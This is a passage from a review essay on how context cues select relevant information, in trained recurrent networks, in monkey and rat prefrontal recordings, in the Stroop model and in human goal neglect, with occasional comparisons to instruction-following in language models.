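Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from random starting weights and fitted circuits to each. The circuits fell into three groups. Two of the groups treated the left and right stimuli unequally, but context nodes inhibited irrelevant sensory nodes in all three. The caution about the 1,000 networks applies here too, because gradient descent produced all 200.

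Langdon and Engel and Pagan and colleagues also appear to disagree about what to call the mechanism. Langdon and Engel found a selection vector that changed with context in their networks, which they regard as a local linear description of the inhibition. Pagan and colleagues classify an idealised version of the circuit as pure indirect input modulation. Both descriptions can be correct, because the label depends on whether the network is described by its units' summed inputs or by their outputs. Suppose the motion cue lowers the summed input of a colour unit to −10, and a pulse of red raises it by 1. The sum rises by as much as it would under the colour cue, but the unit's output stays at 0. Under either description, red affects the choice under the colour cue but not under the motion cue, so the cue reroutes the computation between stimulus and choice.

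### Why the rank of the connections matters

A network's design also limits which mechanism training can find. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, studied this with networks whose recurrent connections have a low rank. The form of the connections in a rank-one network of N units shows why it can use only input modulation:

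J = mnᵀ / N

The weights in n combine the units' outputs, and the result feeds back along the pattern m. If we describe the network's state by the units' outputs, the selection vector always points along n, and a cue can't change its direction because n is part of the weights. A cue can still change the units' slopes, and therefore how much of a stimulus appears in the outputs that n combines.

Rank-one networks nevertheless learned the task. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, the selection vector stayed the same while the direction of the stimulus signal changed with the cue. Training therefore does not always favour selection vector modulation.

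Additional ranks allow the network to form intermediate signals between the stimulus and the decision. Let d be the strength of the direct route from stimulus to decision, a the strength of the step from the stimulus to an intermediate signal, and b the strength of the step from there to the decision. A pulse of size one then has the total effect d + ab. With Δ for the difference between contexts and a bar for their average, as before,

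Δ(d + ab) = (Δd + Δa · b̄) + ā · Δb

The terms in brackets are input modulation, because they involve connections from the stimulus. The last term is selection vector modulation. If d = 0 and a = 1 in both contexts, while b rises from 0 to 1 when the feature becomes relevant, the whole difference comes from the last term. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network this way, with an intermediate signal for each feature. Both features always reached their intermediate signals, and the cue controlled which one went on to the decision.

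The formula suggests that networks with more complex connections should rely more on selection vector modulation, because it can use every later connection, while input modulation can use only those that leave the stimulus. To test this, the group measured the effective dimension of the connections in 3,892 trained networks without a rank limit. Effective dimension is close to 1 if a single pattern dominates the connections and 3 if three patterns are equally strong. It had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the share of selection vector modulation. The number of available routes may also help explain why the networks of Pagan and colleagues clustered where they did.

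Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the mechanism from activity alone. Intermediate signals rise and fall between the stimulus and the choice, and the share of activity in such patterns correlated at 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation. A journal reviewer doubted that the method would generalize, because a brain, or a network trained on many other tasks, has much activity unrelated to the task. When Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant activity to their trained networks, the correlation disappeared. They also constructed two networks with identical activity, one using input modulation and the other selection vector modulation.

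This pair of networks shows that no general method can infer the mechanism from activity alone. The index worked in the original networks because most of their activity served the single task they had learned. A language model is much more like the reviewer's difficult case, so identifying its mechanisms requires evidence from interventions or the weights as well as recordings of its activity.

### One network for many tasks

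A network with only two rules gives little indication of how a cue would work among many computations. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks, most of which involved directions on a circle. Some tasks required the network to respond towards or away from a stimulus, either at once or after a delay. Others required it to compare or categorise two stimuli. A separate input for each task indicated the current rule throughout the trial.

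The networks reused parts of their dynamics across tasks. Driscoll and colleagues call these parts dynamical motifs. One example is a ring attractor, a ring of stable states that stores a direction much as a line attractor stores a total. To test whether two tasks shared a motif, the researchers blended the tasks' rule inputs in small steps and tracked the network's resting states. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant states moved smoothly without changing stability.

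In a network trained on just two tasks, one rule required a response towards a remembered stimulus and the other a response in the opposite direction. While the stimulus was present, the rule determined which of two stable states the activity approached. After the stimulus disappeared, the network used the same ring attractor for both tasks to store the response direction and produce the answer. The rule therefore rerouted the computation at the stage where the stimulus became a planned response. At the later stages it came closer to relocating the computation, since it only shifted the ring slightly.

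Networks trained on 15 tasks showed both relocation and rerouting. Two categorisation tasks shared an unstable state that drove the activity away from the category boundary, and changing the rule only moved this state. Switching between a delayed response away from the stimulus and an immediate response towards it made the relevant resting state jump to a distant location and changed the dynamics around it. The networks also started from nearby states in tasks where they handled the stimulus similarly, so the distance that an instruction moves their activity gives some indication of how much the later computation will change. The evidence that tasks share dynamics is stronger than the evidence that they don't, because Driscoll and colleagues followed only the straight path between two rule inputs, and a different path might have avoided the jump.

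Lesions confirmed that the motifs mattered for behaviour. Silencing the units most active in delayed responses impaired the tasks that needed a delayed response. Stimulus processing was almost unchanged, but the ring attractor could no longer rotate to the position from which it drives the output. Silencing the units for "away" responses had little effect on responses towards the stimulus. Networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs, so the sharing was not due to the networks' limited size.

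Driscoll and colleagues also tested how much a new instruction can achieve while the rest of the network stays fixed. They left out the task of remembering a direction and responding away from it, trained a network on the other 14 tasks, and then trained only the rule input for the missing task. This input is one number per unit, comparable to the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained for transformers. The network learned the task quickly. Earlier training on just two tasks was enough if one involved the "away" response and the other involved memory. Without earlier practice at "away" responses, learning was slow and unreliable, although some networks succeeded by forming a new resting state. Training the rule input alone worked less well for two tasks that required judging whether stimuli matched, which had no close counterpart among the others.

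As in Petrov and colleagues' number tasks, the new input worked best when it could combine operations the network had already learned. It occasionally produced a new operation, but training worked much better for that.

A network can also behave as instructed when the cue contributes little, and only a test that removes or changes the cue would reveal this. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice between options. For four of these tasks, the rule cue became largely redundant because the tasks shared an internal context. It remained critical for the fifth, a sequential task that depended on working memory.

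### Instructions in words

The rule inputs in these experiments are arbitrary labels, so a new label, unlike a sentence, carries no information about what to do. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, trained recurrent networks on 50 similar tasks with instructions in English. A language model, already trained on text and kept fixed, processed each sentence, and an adjustable linear layer turned the result into 64 numbers for the recurrent network. Each task had 15 wordings for training and five for testing. On new wordings of familiar tasks, the best network was 97 per cent correct.

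In a harder test, Riveland and Pouget trained networks on 45 of 50 tasks and measured their performance on the first attempt at the five new ones. They repeated this with different sets of tasks.

| Source of task information | Correct on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary label | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 57% |
| Word counts only | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters | 68% |
| SBERT | 79% |
| SBERT, larger version | 83% |
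| Hand-coded description of the task's components | 88% |

The arbitrary label gives 39 per cent rather than zero because all the tasks share some requirements, such as waiting for the signal to respond. SBERT is a language model with additional training on the logical relations between sentences. It did better than the much larger GPT-2 XL, which suggests that the quality of the sentence representation matters more than the size of the model that produces it. A simple count of words also did better than the smaller GPT-2, perhaps because a single word such as "stronger" or "weaker" often distinguishes one task from another.

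To check that the networks used the meaning of the instruction, Riveland and Pouget presented the stimuli of one unseen task with the instruction for another. Performance fell most in the networks that had generalised best, so the stimuli alone evidently did not determine what these networks did. Individual units also changed their responses to stimuli according to the meaning of the instruction, as one would expect if the instruction reroutes the computation.

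These unseen tasks were new combinations of familiar parts. When Riveland and Pouget withheld four to six tasks from the same family, performance fell from 83 to 71 per cent for the larger SBERT network and from 88 to 72 per cent for the network with hand-coded descriptions. Even an accurate task description was less useful when the network had practised fewer of the relevant skills.

None of these experiments gives a network two conflicting instructions. During training the cue is always correct, and following it is the only way to reduce the error, so nothing rewards ranking one instruction above another. The cue also arrives through its own input, so no part of the stimulus can be mistaken for an instruction. The experiments can show how an irrelevant feature loses its influence and how damage restores that influence, but not which of two conflicting instructions a network would follow.

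A language model receives its instructions and its material through the same channel, as tokens. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) made an early link between the two kinds of research in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*. They trained a small, attention-only transformer on a sequence task modelled on a test of working memory. Its attention came to resemble the gates built into earlier models of the brain, which control what enters memory and what leaves it to guide a response. This kind of selection can therefore develop in a transformer too. However, like the recurrent networks, this transformer learned a single small task in which following the instruction was always correct.

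## Recordings from monkeys and rats that switch between rules

Monkeys and rats can learn two rules for the same stimuli and switch between them when a cue changes. They switch quickly, which suggests that the cue changes the activity of existing circuits without the animals relearning the task. A brain in this situation resembles a network with fixed weights, but researchers can record only a small sample of its neurons and rarely know how those neurons connect. Many researchers study what happens to information that the current rule makes irrelevant. The brain might filter it out before it reaches the region that forms the decision, or let it in and keep it from affecting the choice.

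### Irrelevant motion in the prefrontal cortex

Mante and colleagues recorded from two macaques, A and F, while the animals reported either the motion or the colour of the dots. The electrodes were in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in choosing and making eye movements. They picked up 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that could each come from several neurons. Because the researchers recorded most of these in separate sessions, they averaged each one over trials of the same type and combined the averages into one artificial population.

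Single neurons typically responded to several things at once, such as the colour of the dots and the coming choice. The group therefore used regression to find four axes in the space of population activity that tracked choice, motion, colour and context. While the dots were on the screen, activity moved gradually along the choice axis. It also moved along the motion and colour axes, further when the evidence was stronger, and returned along those two axes by about the time the dots disappeared.

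In the colour context, irrelevant motion moved the activity along the motion axis almost as far as relevant motion did in the motion context. This should not have happened if the brain filtered out irrelevant motion early. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity farther than moderate relevant motion did, yet it hardly affected the monkeys' choices, whereas the moderate relevant motion affected them a great deal. The size of the motion signal therefore could not explain whether the animals used it. Mante and colleagues concluded that the selection happens late, in the same prefrontal circuit that adds up the evidence.

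They also considered whether the context might turn the motion signal towards the choice axis, or the choice axis towards the motion signal. Both directions stayed nearly the same. The activity mainly changed location, occupying a separate region in each context. The recordings thus looked like relocation, although the monkeys' behaviour showed that the effect of motion on the choice had changed. The trained network offered an explanation of how such a shift could reroute the computation, but the recordings did not test that explanation directly.

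The evidence against early filtering was also incomplete, since it covered motion in both monkeys but colour in only one. In monkey F, colour had only a weak effect along the colour axis, and the activity it produced resembled the pattern for a choice, as early filtering would predict. Mante and colleagues could therefore neither accept nor reject early filtering for colour in this animal. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a different statistical method and again found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in the prefrontal cortex.

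### A task made of separate pulses

Moving dots supply evidence continuously, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one piece. Pagan and colleagues therefore built a task for rats out of brief sounds. The rat hears 5-millisecond tones for 1.3 seconds, at a rate of about 40 a second. Each tone comes from the left or the right and is either high or low, so each one gives evidence about both location and frequency. In the location context, the rat must turn to the side that played more tones. In the frequency context, it must turn right if more tones were high and left if more were low. A sound and a pattern of lights at the start of each trial indicate the context, which stays the same for at least 30 trials. Most rats took two to five months to learn the task, after which they could switch rules within four trials.

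The group recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats, with 2,047 coming from one rat and only 54 from another. Five of the rats had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, which some researchers regard as the rat's counterpart of the monkey's frontal eye field, and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. In three rats, the group used light to silence the frontal orienting fields on both sides of the brain, and found that the animals needed this region to perform the task accurately. This does not show that the region selects the evidence, because silencing it would reduce accuracy just as much if another region made the selection and the frontal orienting fields only added up the result.

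When Pagan and colleagues repeated the monkey analysis on the rat data, location and frequency were again clearly visible in the activity even when they were irrelevant. The choice axes for the two rules were on average only 1.6 degrees apart, and in six of the seven rats the angle did not differ significantly from zero. The group could therefore use a single axis to compare how far a pulse moved the activity under each rule. This may not be possible everywhere in the brain, since another group has reported that the choice axis in the monkey's parietal cortex rotates between two contexts.

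### Why averages hide the mechanism

The mathematics of evidence accumulation distinguishes contexts that act on a pulse at once from contexts that act on it gradually. An average over whole trials blurs this difference. Suppose a relevant pulse eventually moves the activity one unit further along the choice axis than an irrelevant one, and pulses arrive at a steady rate r. If the full difference appears at once, then after t seconds the averages for relevant and irrelevant evidence are this far apart:

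rt

If the difference instead builds up as 1 − exp(−t/τ) after each pulse, they are this far apart:

r[t − τ(1 − exp(−t/τ))]

With τ = 0.1 seconds, the gap at the end of a 1.3-second trial is 1.2r instead of 1.3r, about 8 per cent smaller. Both gaps grow almost in a straight line and would be hard to tell apart in noisy recordings. Immediately after a single pulse, however, the difference is one unit in the first case and zero in the second.

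The rat task makes single pulses accessible because their times are random but exactly known. The analysis of the neural data has four steps:

1. For each neuron, a regression estimates how its firing changes in the 0.65 seconds after a pulse. It does so separately for location and frequency, and for each context, while allowing for the rat's choice, the context and the time within the trial.
2. The estimates for all the neurons in one rat give the path of the population's activity after a typical pulse. The researchers measure how far this path has moved along the choice axis at each moment.
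3. They subtract the movement that the feature causes when it is irrelevant from the movement it causes when it is relevant.
4. They fit a straight line to this difference. A flat line means that the context acts at once, as in direct input modulation. A rising line means that the context acts gradually, as in indirect input modulation or selection vector modulation.

A parallel analysis uses only the rat's choices. It divides the trial into 26 intervals of 50 milliseconds and estimates how much the evidence in each interval contributes to the choice, again comparing relevant with irrelevant evidence. The difference between the two should be the same for early and late pulses if context acts at once, but small for pulses just before the decision if it acts gradually.

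A rat whose neural difference rises steeply after a pulse should therefore have a behavioural difference that shrinks steeply towards the end of the trial. Pagan and colleagues tested this with two features in each of seven rats, which gave 14 pairs of slopes. The correlation was −0.73 (P < 0.01), negative as the theory predicts. They calculated the neural slopes from pulses in the first half of the trial and the behavioural slopes from pulses in the second half, so chance patterns in one set of pulses could not have produced the correlation.

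A correlation of this size accounts for about half of the variation in the slopes. It supports the idea that position along the choice axis determines the choice, or at least closely follows whatever does, and that context acts at different speeds in different rats. But the 14 pairs came from only seven animals, and for location or frequency alone the correlation was −0.71 but statistically weaker (P < 0.1). A steep slope does not show whether context changes the circuit's inputs or its dynamics. Even a flat slope leaves some doubt, because a change in the circuit that takes effect faster than the analysis can measure would look like a change in the input.

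### Equal performance, different mechanisms

The slopes varied widely from rat to rat, with no typical speed, and a rat's speed for location did not appear to predict its speed for frequency. Pagan and colleagues found the same variety in the choices of a larger group of 18 rats, all of which performed the task well. So two animals can follow the same rule about equally well even though the rule acts on the evidence differently in each, and one animal can treat two kinds of evidence differently.

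This variety matters for how researchers report such experiments. If half the rats had flat slopes and half had steep ones, the average slope would be moderate and would describe none of them. Training may not remove these differences, because rewarding correct answers favours one mixture of mechanisms over another only if the mixtures lead to different errors.

Monkeys A and F also differed, in their responses to motion as well as colour. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found signs that monkey F's prefrontal cortex added up motion evidence strongly in both contexts, which matched the animal's choices. Monkey F had learned the colour rule, but the rule did not fully remove the influence of motion.

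### Suppression in the same monkey data

Langdon and Engel reached a different conclusion about the monkeys. They fitted their eight-node circuit to the recordings of Mante and colleagues, using 727 neurons from monkey A and 574 from monkey F. In both monkeys, the signal along the fitted circuit's motion axis was significantly weaker when motion was irrelevant, and the same was true for colour. The context nodes again inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature.

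When Langdon and Engel set the connections between the nodes to zero and fitted the model again, most of this suppression disappeared. Relevant and irrelevant signals now looked similar along the model's axes, as Mante and colleagues had found. A simple case shows how both results can be correct. Suppose motion of strength m produces the activity (m, m) when it is relevant and (m, 0) when it is irrelevant. The suppression is then complete along the second coordinate and absent along the first. The regression used by Mante and colleagues finds the directions that best track the motion of the dots, whereas the circuit model is fitted to find directions whose interactions can also produce the choice.

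Both analyses therefore show that irrelevant information is present in the prefrontal cortex, but not which of the two kinds of signal affects the choice. Langdon and Engel could test this in an artificial network by pushing the activity along each axis, but nobody had done this in the monkeys. For the monkeys, they relied on trials in which motion and colour favoured different targets and the animal chose wrongly. The irrelevant feature was less suppressed on these error trials than on correct trials, in both contexts and both animals.

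We would expect this if suppression normally keeps the irrelevant feature out of the decision. But a monkey that misread the cue would show the same pattern, because it would treat the wrong feature as relevant. So we cannot tell from the error trials whether the monkey failed to take in the rule or failed to apply it.

The fitted circuit also accounted for only 11 per cent of the total variation in monkey A's prefrontal recordings and 7 per cent in monkey F's. A model without connections between the nodes accounted for 0.6 and 1.1 per cent. The fitted circuit also cannot show where in the brain the suppression takes place, because it receives the same stimulus signals in both contexts. If an earlier region had already weakened the irrelevant feature, the circuit could reproduce this only through its own inhibition.

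Flesch and colleagues, whose small networks were described earlier, also reported that irrelevant features were compressed in the monkey data. *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (2023) traces their disagreement with Mante and colleagues to two differences in how the groups analysed recordings from the same neurons.

### Two models that fit equally well

There is a more serious disagreement about what the context changes. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted the monkey recordings with models of the form

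x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x is a summary of the population's activity, and u is the motion and colour evidence. The matrix A determines how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next, and B determines how the evidence enters. The group fitted each model jointly to correct trials from both contexts, allowing only certain parts to differ between contexts. It then tested how well each model predicted activity for combinations of motion and colour left out of the fit.

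| What can differ between contexts | Fit to monkey A's recordings |
|---|---|
| Only the starting state | Much worse than the others |
| The dynamics, A | Good |
| The inputs, B | About equally good |
| Both A and B | No real improvement |

The first model is the closest thing in these experiments to a test of pure relocation. If the starting states for the two contexts differ by d, then after t steps the activity differs by Aᵗd, whatever the stimulus was. The context can therefore shift the activity without changing how motion or colour affects it. The model's poor fit is evidence that the rule does more than shift the activity. Relocation may still matter, though, because the brain is not a linear system, and a shift in activity could itself change A or B, as in the network of Mante and colleagues.

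Of the middle two models, the one with changed dynamics has the same evidence entering the prefrontal cortex in both contexts, and the circuit preserves it only when it is relevant. In the one with changed inputs, the circuit always works the same way, but the evidence enters in a slightly different form. For monkey A, the changed-inputs model required the motion signal to be 38 per cent weaker when irrelevant and the colour signal to be 22 per cent weaker, with modest changes in the direction of both. Some studies of sensory regions have found that attention has effects of this size.

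The later models weaken Mante and colleagues' argument against changes in the inputs, which rested on how stable the motion and colour signals looked. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues plotted the activity of the changed-input model along the original axes, its signals looked stable too. The recordings still count against complete early filtering, since the irrelevant evidence is plainly present, but they are compatible with partial filtering.

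A good fit can establish little here. The group also fitted both models to activity from a trained network that, by design, received the same inputs in both contexts, so the changed-input model was wrong. It still fitted as well as the other model, but only with a very large number of dimensions and extreme amplification of some signals, which might have served as a warning. Neither model showed these warning signs when fitted to the monkeys' neural activity.

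The same work suggests that the trained network is too simple a model of the prefrontal cortex. The monkey data required 16 to 18 dimensions, many more than the four that describe the task. The evidence also seemed to pass through two stages that the trained network did not show, first along directions in which activity rotated and faded quickly, and then along others in which it persisted. Aoi and colleagues had also found two phases, but in the reverse order, with a straight accumulation followed by a rotation, so the order found in these recordings depends partly on the method.

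### Selection in the auditory cortex

The monkey and rat recordings discussed so far come from frontal regions, so they provide only indirect evidence about earlier stages. Recordings from six rats at the University of California, Berkeley, include a sensory region. Each rat heard a quarter-second sound that combined a burst of noise from the left or right with a high- or low-pitched warble. In some blocks of trials, the noise's location determined whether the rat should go to a port for a reward or stay still, and in others the warble's pitch did.

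Neurons in the primary auditory cortex carried both features under both rules, but when a feature was relevant and called for a movement, it also produced activity along an additional direction. The medial prefrontal cortex carried only the relevant feature, which appeared there later than in the auditory cortex. This is evidence that selection happens before the information reaches the prefrontal cortex, although the auditory cortex does not discard the irrelevant feature.

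The rule had already changed the activity of many auditory neurons before the sound began. Of 130 neurons, 48 were less active in location blocks, 36 were less active in pitch blocks, and 46 showed no clear difference. Each of the first two groups selected the relevant sound in the blocks where it had been less active beforehand. A recurrent network trained on a similar task provides a possible explanation. Its context input pushed some units to a flat part of their response curve, much like a shift across the bend in max(0, x). If the neurons work the same way, relocation before the sound causes rerouting when the sound arrives. The recordings fit this account, but they don't directly measure the neurons' response curves.

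The role of the prefrontal cortex is less certain. A two-region model reproduces the main findings if the prefrontal region stores the rule and sends it to the auditory region. But the modellers built in that connection, and the experiment did not record from both regions at once. The signal could also come through another region, such as the thalamus.

These results conflict more directly with those of Pagan and colleagues, who found that the frontal cortex of rats represented irrelevant evidence. Brain area offers only a partial explanation. Most of their neurons came from the frontal orienting fields, but 210 came from the medial prefrontal cortex, and they found no systematic difference between the two regions. The difference in tasks may matter more, since one required the rats to add up about fifty pulses and the other to respond to a single short sound. Pagan and colleagues suggest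 that early filtering could vary between tasks and individuals.

### What a targeted push could decide

The main open question for the monkeys is whether the rule changes the inputs, the dynamics or both. To find an experiment that could answer it, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues used their models to simulate a brief push to the population's activity along different directions at the start of a trial. Some pushes grew before they faded when the rule changed the dynamics, whereas pushes faded from the start when it changed the inputs. A model that combined both changes fell in between. Researchers could look for this difference directly in the recorded activity. Briefly removing the motion or colour from the screen would be much easier, but it produced only subtle differences between the models in simulation.

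Researchers could also use a push to settle the dispute over suppression, by repeating in monkeys the comparison of axes that Langdon and Engel made in their artificial network. They cannot answer either question by silencing a whole region, because that removes every pattern of activity there at once.

Such an experiment would need to control the activity of many neurons in a chosen pattern. Researchers would also have to test each feature separately in each animal, because rats that performed equally well differed in how quickly the rule acted. Nobody yet knows whether the rule also changes the inputs in some rats and the dynamics in others.

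## Instructions that people understand but do not carry out

The rats that judged tones took months to learn their two rules, but a person can apply a new rule immediately after hearing it once. *The cognitive neuroscience of implementing novel instructions* (Brass, 2022) describes this as a fundamental difference between humans and other animals. Human experiments are therefore the closer comparison for a language model that receives a new instruction. People can also repeat an instruction back, so researchers can check separately whether they remember it and whether they follow it.

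### Naming the colour of a word

In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured ink and either read the word or name the ink colour. If GREEN appears in red ink and the task is to name the ink colour, the right answer is "red", but long practice at reading favours "green". In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) report that people usually take 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 to name a patch of colour. A conflicting word slows colour naming by about 100 milliseconds, while a matching word speeds it up by 20 to 50. The ink colour has almost no effect on reading, even when it appears 400 milliseconds before the word, so the greater speed of reading can't fully explain why words interfere with colour naming.

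Cohen and colleagues explained the pattern with a small network. A colour pathway and a word pathway lead through separate intermediate units to shared units for the responses "red" and "green". An intermediate unit with net input n has the activity

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−n))

Each of these units has a bias of −4, a constant that keeps it nearly inactive. The instruction enters through two task units, one for each task. When the colour-naming unit is on, it adds 4 to the net input of every intermediate unit in the colour pathway, which brings that input to 0, while the units in the word pathway stay at −4. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) describes the task units as also reducing activity in the other pathway, but in the 1990 simulations that pathway stayed at its low resting level.

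The slope of this activity curve is p(1 − p). At a net input of 0, p is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. At −4, p and the slope are both about 0.018. A small change in the stimulus therefore affects a unit in the selected pathway about fourteen times as much as one in the unselected pathway. Cohen and colleagues give the slope in the middle of the curve as approximately 1, but their formula gives 0.25. The size of the advantage also depends partly on how they fitted the model. They varied the resting input of the unselected pathway between −4 and −4.9 to match different experiments, and at −4.9 the factor is 34.

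The task unit adds the same 4 to both colour units whatever the stimulus is, so this is another relocation that reroutes what follows, as in the two-channel network. But unlike in that network, some information about the irrelevant word always gets through, because the logistic curve is never completely flat.

### Why a habit can still win

The factor of fourteen holds only for small changes, and a real stimulus produces a large one. Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours. Afterwards, a word excited its intermediate unit with a strength of 2.63, compared with 2.20 for a colour. An unattended word therefore raises its unit's net input from −4 to −1.37, which moves the unit partway up the curve, from an activity of 0.018 to 0.20.

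Each stimulus excites one intermediate unit in its pathway and inhibits the other, and the difference between their activities measures how strongly the pathway favours one response. If inhibition is as strong as excitation, this difference is 0.80 for an attended colour, 0.14 for an unattended colour and 0.20 for an unattended word. The connections from the intermediate units to the responses are also stronger for words. Suppose, for illustration, that they are three times as strong. The word then contributes 3 × 0.20 = 0.60, and the outcome depends on how active the colour-naming unit is:

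| Signal from the colour-naming unit | Support for the colour | Support for the word | Stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.60 | Word |
| Half strength (+2) | 0.54 | 0.60 | Word |
| Full strength (+4) | 0.80 | 0.60 | Colour |

At half strength, the instruction almost quadruples the effect of the colour, but the word still has a larger effect on the network's response. If the word's connections were five times as strong as the colour's, this would be true even with the instruction at full strength. This is a simple example of an override, in which someone has received an instruction but a habit, a competing instruction or the context determines what they do. The instruction has changed the response map in the right direction, but whether the change is large enough depends on the strength of the competing influence.

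Cohen and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied the task signal in their simulations. Colour naming needed a stronger signal when it competed with words than when it competed with the names of newly learned shapes, which were weaker competitors. Even word reading slowed when its signal was weak.

The shapes came from an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar, who taught people to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. After 72 practice trials per shape, a conflicting ink colour slowed shape naming, but the shapes had no effect on colour naming. After 2,520 trials per shape, spread over 20 days, the shapes strongly interfered with colour naming, and the ink had much less effect on shape naming. Practice in naming the shapes had made the same instruction, to name the colour, harder to follow. The model reproduced this reversal, but it produced too little interference at the intermediate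 stage, when shape naming and colour naming interfered with each other about equally in people.

The model leaves out the step that turns a sentence into a task signal. Cohen and colleagues assumed that another part of the system had already interpreted the instruction. At first, their network was much slower than people at naming the new shapes. They corrected this by adding an extra route with ready-made connections, which stood in for whatever lets people perform a task before practising it.

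### Bias signals from the prefrontal cortex

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, proposed that neurons in the prefrontal cortex serve as the task units. In their theory, these neurons stay active while a goal is relevant and send bias signals to other regions, favouring the pathways that the task needs. Competing neurons in those regions inhibit one another, which suppresses the irrelevant pathways without direct inhibition from the prefrontal cortex.

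Their example is a person who habitually looks left before crossing a street and then visits England, where traffic comes from the right. The visitor looks to the right as long as the knowledge of being in England stays active. If that activity subsides, the visitor is likely to look left again. With enough repetition, the connections for looking right become strong enough to work without a bias signal.

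Miller and Cohen describe the role of the prefrontal cortex as "modulatory rather than transmissive". Information travels from stimulus to response through other regions, and the prefrontal cortex acts like a railway switch operator. This fits some effects of frontal damage. Patients can often perform the parts of a complex action but fail to coordinate them. One patient, for example, stirred the coffee before adding the cream. In a card-sorting test where the rule changes between shape, colour and number, patients learn the first rule with little difficulty but cannot adapt when it changes.

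The theory is harder to reconcile with the monkey recordings, which Mante and colleagues explained by selection within the circuit that forms the decision. Part of the conflict may be anatomical, because many of those recordings came from around the frontal eye field, which Miller and Cohen draw next to the prefrontal cortex.

Miller and Cohen also distinguish control through activity, which can change instantly, from control through connection weights, which they associate with the hippocampus. In their metaphor, the hippocampus lays new track and the prefrontal cortex switches between existing tracks. Switching is the closer parallel to a language model with fixed weights. But Miller and Cohen doubt that the prefrontal cortex already holds a pattern for every possible task, such as "wink whenever I say bumblydoodle". They think it more likely that the brain also forms new representations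 when needed, perhaps with help from fast learning in the hippocampus. If so, a person who follows a new instruction may be changing connection weights as well as activity, and the comparison with a language model is only partial.

### Rules that people can state but do not follow

Duncan has studied what he and his co-workers call goal neglect, in which people can state a rule that appears to have no control over what they do. A visitor who forgets about English traffic, by contrast, has temporarily lost the instruction. Goal neglect is typical of patients with major frontal damage, but it also occurs in healthy people.

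Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, tested 88 people aged 19 to 65, chosen to cover a wide range of intelligence test scores. Each person did two tasks, one with pictures of animals and one with coloured shapes. Each task had five rules that linked different kinds of display to different key presses. Participants saw each rule on its own screen for 30 seconds, with an example. The experimenters then asked participants how they would respond to each kind of display, corrected mistakes and repeated the questions until all the answers were right. Participants did 16 practice trials, then 40 test trials with 2.3 seconds to respond to each display. At the end, the experimenters asked about the rules again.

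On average, people responded correctly 56 per cent of the time. Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if someone got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, and people neglected 28 per cent of the rules. In 65 per cent of these cases, they still described the rule correctly at the end. So in about 18 per cent of all cases, people could state a rule they had rarely or never applied.

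Performance on the rules had a correlation of 0.57 with the test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Its correlations with four standard tests of short-term memory were lower, between 0.35 and 0.45, although the difference was not significant for the best of them, a test of memory for positions. The correlation with fluid intelligence stayed at 0.57 when Duncan and colleagues excluded every rule that a person could not describe afterwards, so forgetting does not explain it. In *Task structure complexity and goal neglect in typically developing children*, Roberts and Anderson found that children's performance also depended on current fluid intelligence and not on age.

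These results establish that a person can retain a rule and fail to apply it, but it is less clear what happens at the moment of failure. People could retrieve a rule when answering the final questions, but it may not have been active while the displays were going past. Miller and Cohen's theory could therefore explain some cases of neglect, in which the bias signal fades and the person later answers correctly from a separate long-term memory of the instructions. The 25 per cent threshold is also arbitrary, as Duncan and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who tried to apply a rule but ran out of time would count as neglecting it.

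People can also neglect an instruction without a strong habit overriding it. In the Stroop task, an identifiable habit competes with the instruction, but these tasks had no strong habit to compete with it, only four other new rules.

### Whether the trouble starts with the instructions

Duncan and colleagues think that people must turn instructions into a mental program that specifies what to do and when, and that parts of a complex program can drop out. Their main evidence is that neglect depends more on how many rules the instructions contain than on how much a person has to do on any one trial. In a 2008 experiment, people monitored letters in some blocks of trials and numbers in others, and a cue during each trial told them which side to watch next. They neglected this cue more often if they had heard the instructions for both kinds of block at the start than if they heard each set just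 before they needed it. The extra rules increased neglect even when people knew they could ignore them for the time being.

Later work complicates this account. In *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, Bhandari and Duncan (2014) showed that when a task divides into separate parts, neglect depends on the complexity of each part, not on the total number of rules. They also found that neglect develops over the first few trials and then stabilises, so people must still be building or losing the program as they begin to act.

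Another objection is that people may fail to follow a rule because the task moves on before they recall it, even if the original program was complete. In *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017) varied both the amount of instruction and the interval between stimuli. They suggest that the speed at which people can maintain goals may limit how well they do it. Slow retrieval and a complex program could both contribute, since a larger program may take longer to consult. Dividing the instructions into parts should help if the program is too complex, while slowing the task should help if retrieval is too slow.

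### Knowing a rule and being ready to use it

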